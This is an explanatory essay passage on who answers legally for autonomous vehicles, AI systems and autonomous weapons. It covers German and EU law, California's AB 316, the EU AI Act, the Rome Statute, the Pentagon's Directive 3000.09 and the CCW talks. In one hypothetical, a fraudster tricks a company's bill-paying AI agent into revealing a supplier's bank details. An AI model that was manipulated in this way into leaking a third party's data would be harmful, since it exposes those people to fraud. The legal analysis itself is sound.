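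The supervisor works remotely and doesn't have to watch the vehicle all the time. If there is a fallen branch in a shuttle bus's lane, for example, the bus stops and proposes crossing the solid white line. The supervisor checks the sensor data and approves or refuses. She also has to respond to warnings about the vehicle's condition and speak to the passengers if it gets stuck.

The supervisor is in the loop in the control sense, but the vehicle's keeper is the main person who answers for a crash. The keeper has to compensate people the vehicle injures, whether or not anyone was at fault. The limit for deaths and injuries in one accident is €10 million when the vehicle was driving itself, twice the usual amount. The keeper's insurance has to cover the supervisor too. If she approved a manoeuvre without looking and the shuttle killed someone, a court could convict her of negligence. But if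 the shuttle hit a child on an ordinary stretch of road without having sent her any warning, she would have done nothing wrong, and German law wouldn't treat her as at fault.

This seems a fair way to divide the responsibility. The supervisor answers only for decisions she can make, and the company that profits from the shuttle pays for the rest. It works less well if the company gives her too much to do. If she supervises 20 shuttles and six ask for help at once, she may approve a manoeuvre after only a glance. The company chose how many shuttles to give her, so an inquiry should question its managers as well.

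The supervisor also hasn't vouched for the shuttle. She took a job with defined duties and may have had no say in whether the company ran driverless vehicles. German law doesn't allow the vehicle to run without a supervisor, but it doesn't require her to accept responsibility for everything the vehicle does.

### Suing over what an AI did

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, takes a narrower approach. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This rules out an argument like that of the Mars vehicle operator in Matthias's example, who says she never told the vehicle to drive into the hole. It also rules out much of what Air Canada seemed to argue about its chatbot.

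AB 316 doesn't make anyone pay without further proof, though. Suppose a small company uses an AI agent to pay its bills, and a fraudster tricks the agent into revealing a supplier's bank details. If the supplier sues, the company can't defend itself by saying the agent acted alone. But it can still argue that it sensibly limited the agent's access, that nobody could have foreseen the trick, or that someone else was at fault. If the court agrees the company took proper care, the supplier may get nothing. Under AB 316, plaintiffs can therefore still go uncompensated when they have to prove negligence and nobody was negligent.

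The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It imposes civil strict liability, so a manufacturer has to compensate people for injuries that a defective product causes, even if the manufacturer was careful. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, which was also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products remain under the 1985 rules.

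Under the directive, a product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect. Courts can consider its ability to keep learning after the sale, and a manufacturer can't escape liability for a later defect caused by software or updates still under its control. Matthias thought it unjust to hold makers responsible for what their machines learned after leaving the factory. The directive is compatible with his view of blame because it only requires manufacturers to pay.

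Tom, the care home resident whose shoulders the robot wrenched, would have a good claim if the robot went on sale in 2027. The directive excuses a manufacturer if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time made the defect impossible for anyone, not just that manufacturer, to discover, unless national law removes that defence. The manufacturer might argue that nobody had foreseen what would happen when a resident made an unusual request near a lawnmower. But a test in a noisy room might have exposed the fault, so the defence would probably fail.

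The directive could also help Tom get an explanation. If his claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which might show how the robot misread his request. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the robot was defective. But the manufacturer can avoid disclosing anything if Tom accepts a generous settlement.

A victim may also struggle to sue a manufacturer on another continent, so the directive lets her claim against other companies, such as the importer or the manufacturer's representative in the EU. If there is neither, she may be able to claim against the firm that stored and shipped the product. A shop can also become liable if it doesn't identify one of these companies within a month of her asking. These businesses can be liable without having volunteered, but this seems no more unjust than the town's rule for owners of delivery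 robots. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed outside any commercial activity.

The directive is also of little use to someone whose loss isn't an injury or damage to property or data, such as a job applicant whom an AI system wrongly rejects. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. Courts would in some cases have presumed that a defendant's carelessness caused what the AI did, a link that can be hard for a victim to prove. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", and it did so later that year. Claims based on fault therefore still depend on each country's own law.

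### Overseers under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, ignore their output, stop them, and remain aware that they may trust them too much. For some systems that identify people by their faces, two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

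Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority". Both articles therefore require human control, but they don't by themselves make the person exercising it liable for what the system does.

Suppose a bank assigns an employee, Maria, to oversee software that assesses loan applications, and gives her ten seconds for each one. She misses an obvious error and a family loses the chance to buy a house. The bank has probably broken Article 26 of the EU AI Act, because it didn't give her what she needed to do the job. A regulator could fine the bank up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act provides no such fine for Maria and gives the family no right to sue her. If the family asks, Article 86 requires the bank to explain the system's role in the decision.

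Maria's employer can give her the role even if she didn't volunteer, and she could still become a scapegoat inside the bank. If she had been careless, the bank might discipline her or she might have to pay under national law, but she would then be answering for her own carelessness.

Articles 14 and 26 don't yet apply. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's high-risk list, such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

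### What a commander should have known

The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes. A military commander can, however, face criminal punishment for her forces' crimes under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court. This form of command responsibility requires that she had effective control of the forces and failed to prevent or punish the crimes. She must also have known or, "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known" that her forces were committing the crimes or about to. The treaty has been in force since 2002, though the United States, Russia and China have not joined it.

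A prosecutor would have trouble from the start convicting the officer in Sparrow's example under Article 28, which concerns crimes that a commander's forces commit. Most crimes under the treaty require intent and knowledge. If an aircraft can't commit a crime, the officer's forces have committed none for her to answer for. A court could read "forces" to include machines, but criminal courts should be reluctant to stretch a statute against a defendant.

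Even if the court did so, it would have to decide what the officer should have known. In *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, Danaher (2017) discusses the legal scholar Neha Jain's work on this problem, which distinguishes a machine that acts for its own reasons from one whose behaviour depends on sensor data and probabilistic reasoning. Danaher thinks command responsibility might suit a machine that acts for reasons in a way its commander can predict. It suits an adaptive machine badly, because the commander may be unable to predict what the machine will do.

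The answer also depends on how specific her foresight has to be. A court could convict even a careful officer if she only had to foresee a general risk of killing the wrong people, but it could convict hardly anyone if she had to foresee this particular bombing. Danaher notes that lawyers disagree in a similar way over whether recklessness requires a person to recognise the particular harm or only the general kind. He warns that too low a standard could discourage armies from using machines that might have benefits, though campaigners against killer robots may welcome that.

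Article 28 fits better after a machine has already gone wrong. If the aircraft bombs surrendering soldiers on Monday and the officer hears about it, she should know by Tuesday that it might do so again. If she sends it out anyway, a court has much better reason to convict her. She can ground the aircraft and report what happened, but she can't hand it over for trial, as the law expects a commander to do with soldiers who commit crimes.

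Other parts of criminal law cover people who use machines as tools. Danaher gives the example of Grace, who mixes poison with sugar and asks her ten-year-old son to put some in his father's tea. Grace is guilty of the murder, and the boy is innocent. An officer who sent out an aircraft to massacre prisoners would be guilty in much the same way. This doctrine doesn't cover Sparrow's officer, because it requires her to have intended the killing or known that it would happen.

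### Senior officials who approve American weapons

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires designs that leave "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force to the people who command and operate the weapons. It doesn't require a person to approve each strike. According to the Lieber Institute, people who design, approve or use the weapons remain accountable under the policy, and the weapons need realistic testing and a legal review.

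The directive also requires a group of senior officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to approve many autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the military may use them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

This resembles what Champagne and Tonkens proposed in their first paper, where people of high standing accept responsibility before an army deploys the machines. But the officials sign to confirm that a weapon has met requirements such as adequate testing, and they don't agree to go to prison if it kills the wrong people. An official who approved a weapon after reading a false test report would have to explain why she relied on it, but the directive wouldn't make her guilty of anything. The directive is also an internal policy rather than a statute, so a later administration can change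 it without asking Congress.

### The talks in Geneva

Most international discussion of autonomous weapons takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2019 its member states endorsed guiding principles for these discussions. One is that humans must remain responsible for decisions about using weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The principles aren't binding, and this one doesn't specify which human should answer.

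A group of government experts, the GGE on LAWS (for "lethal autonomous weapons systems"), then spent three years on a more detailed text. Its December draft, *Rolling text* (2025), kept the principle and added that states must ensure individual accountability, including by using these weapons within a responsible chain of human command. States would also need ways to investigate possible breaches of the law.

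The draft held states and individuals responsible "for their decisions with regard to LAWS", not for everything the weapons do. This is closer to the view of Himmelreich and Porter, who think people must answer for handing a task to a machine, than to open-ended responsibility. Under this wording, Sparrow's officer would have to account for the launch, but she wouldn't become guilty of the bombing.

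The draft also dealt with unpredictable machines by restricting their use rather than by assigning blame. It prohibited the use of a weapon whose effects people can't anticipate and limit as the laws of war require. States also had to make sure that a weapon can't significantly change the limits of its own mission without a human, for instance by learning during the mission. Sparrow's aircraft might well break both rules. On this approach, an officer shouldn't launch the aircraft, even if he or she offered to take the blame.

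The rule's meaning is less clear for weapons that armies already use. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where. But she may be able to set limits. For example, she might not know which tank a drone will destroy, but know that it can attack only tanks within five kilometres during the next hour. The draft recommended such limits on targets, time, area and the number of attacks, which would make it fairer to expect her to answer for what happened.

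The Red Cross wanted stricter rules. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supported a later draft, but recommended a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The Red Cross finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons wouldn't risk breaking the law, including by attacking soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. A ban would cover Sparrow's case. The Red Cross also wanted to restrict the weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Other objects can stop being military targets before a machine attacks them, as when a bus that carried troops in the morning is later full of civilians.

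Countries and campaigners disagree about how closely accountability depends on control. Stop Killer Robots said in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that people can be meaningfully accountable only if they have meaningful control over the weapon. According to a UN transcript of the experts' final session, Turkey accepted the text on the understanding that references to human control create no new legal standard and don't require constant, direct control. The campaign's claim is more plausible if accountability means punishment than if it means explanation, since an officer can explain a launch even if she lost control of the weapon afterwards.

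The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Their chair presented it a few days later at a meeting recorded in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, and said it included measures on responsibility and accountability. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and thought each state should decide how to exercise human control.

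Whether the responsibility gap exists in law is disputed. ThePrint reported in March 2026 that Russia and the United States argue existing law is enough, while others want new rules to close what they see as gaps in accountability. Existing law binds states and individuals, so it can hold an officer responsible for using a weapon recklessly. It is harder to apply to a careful officer whose weapon does something terrible. A new treaty could not truthfully declare her guilty either, but it could forbid weapons likely to put her in that position.

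The convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a decision to negotiate binding rules. Countries gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reported that around 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon but the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. The convention works by consensus, so a few countries can block an agreement. As of December 2026, no treaty requires a state that launches an autonomous weapon to name in advance the person who will answer for it.

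### Who answers, and for what

| Law or policy | Who answers | Did they agree to? | May the machine run without them? | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | An authorised company or licensed operator | Yes, by applying | No | Orders and fines, with compensation from an insurer |
| German Road Traffic Act | The keeper; the technical supervisor for her own mistakes | The keeper by running the vehicle, the supervisor by taking the job | No | Compensation, and punishment for negligence |
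| California's AB 316 | Whoever the victim can show is liable | Not necessary | Yes | Compensation |
| EU Product Liability Directive | The manufacturer, or another company that supplied the product | Not necessary | Yes | Compensation, and disclosure of evidence |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (postponed) | The developer and the organisation using the system | Not necessary | No, it needs a trained overseer | Fines |
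| Rome Statute, Article 28 | The commander | Not necessary | Yes | Punishment, if she knew or should have known |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Commanders, operators, designers and approvers | By taking the post | Many weapons need senior approval | None specific to the directive |
| Geneva talks | States and individuals, for their decisions | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |

None of these laws makes a person who did nothing wrong criminally liable because she volunteered to answer for a machine. British and German law come closest to requiring a volunteer, but a company that applies for authorisation in Britain risks fines and the loss of its business, and a German supervisor commits a crime only if she does her own job badly. The keeper in Germany and the manufacturer under the EU directive may have to answer for harm that wasn't their fault, but only by paying compensation. A commander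 can go to prison under Article 28, but prosecutors must prove what she knew or should have known, and a signed promise to take the blame wouldn't prove either.
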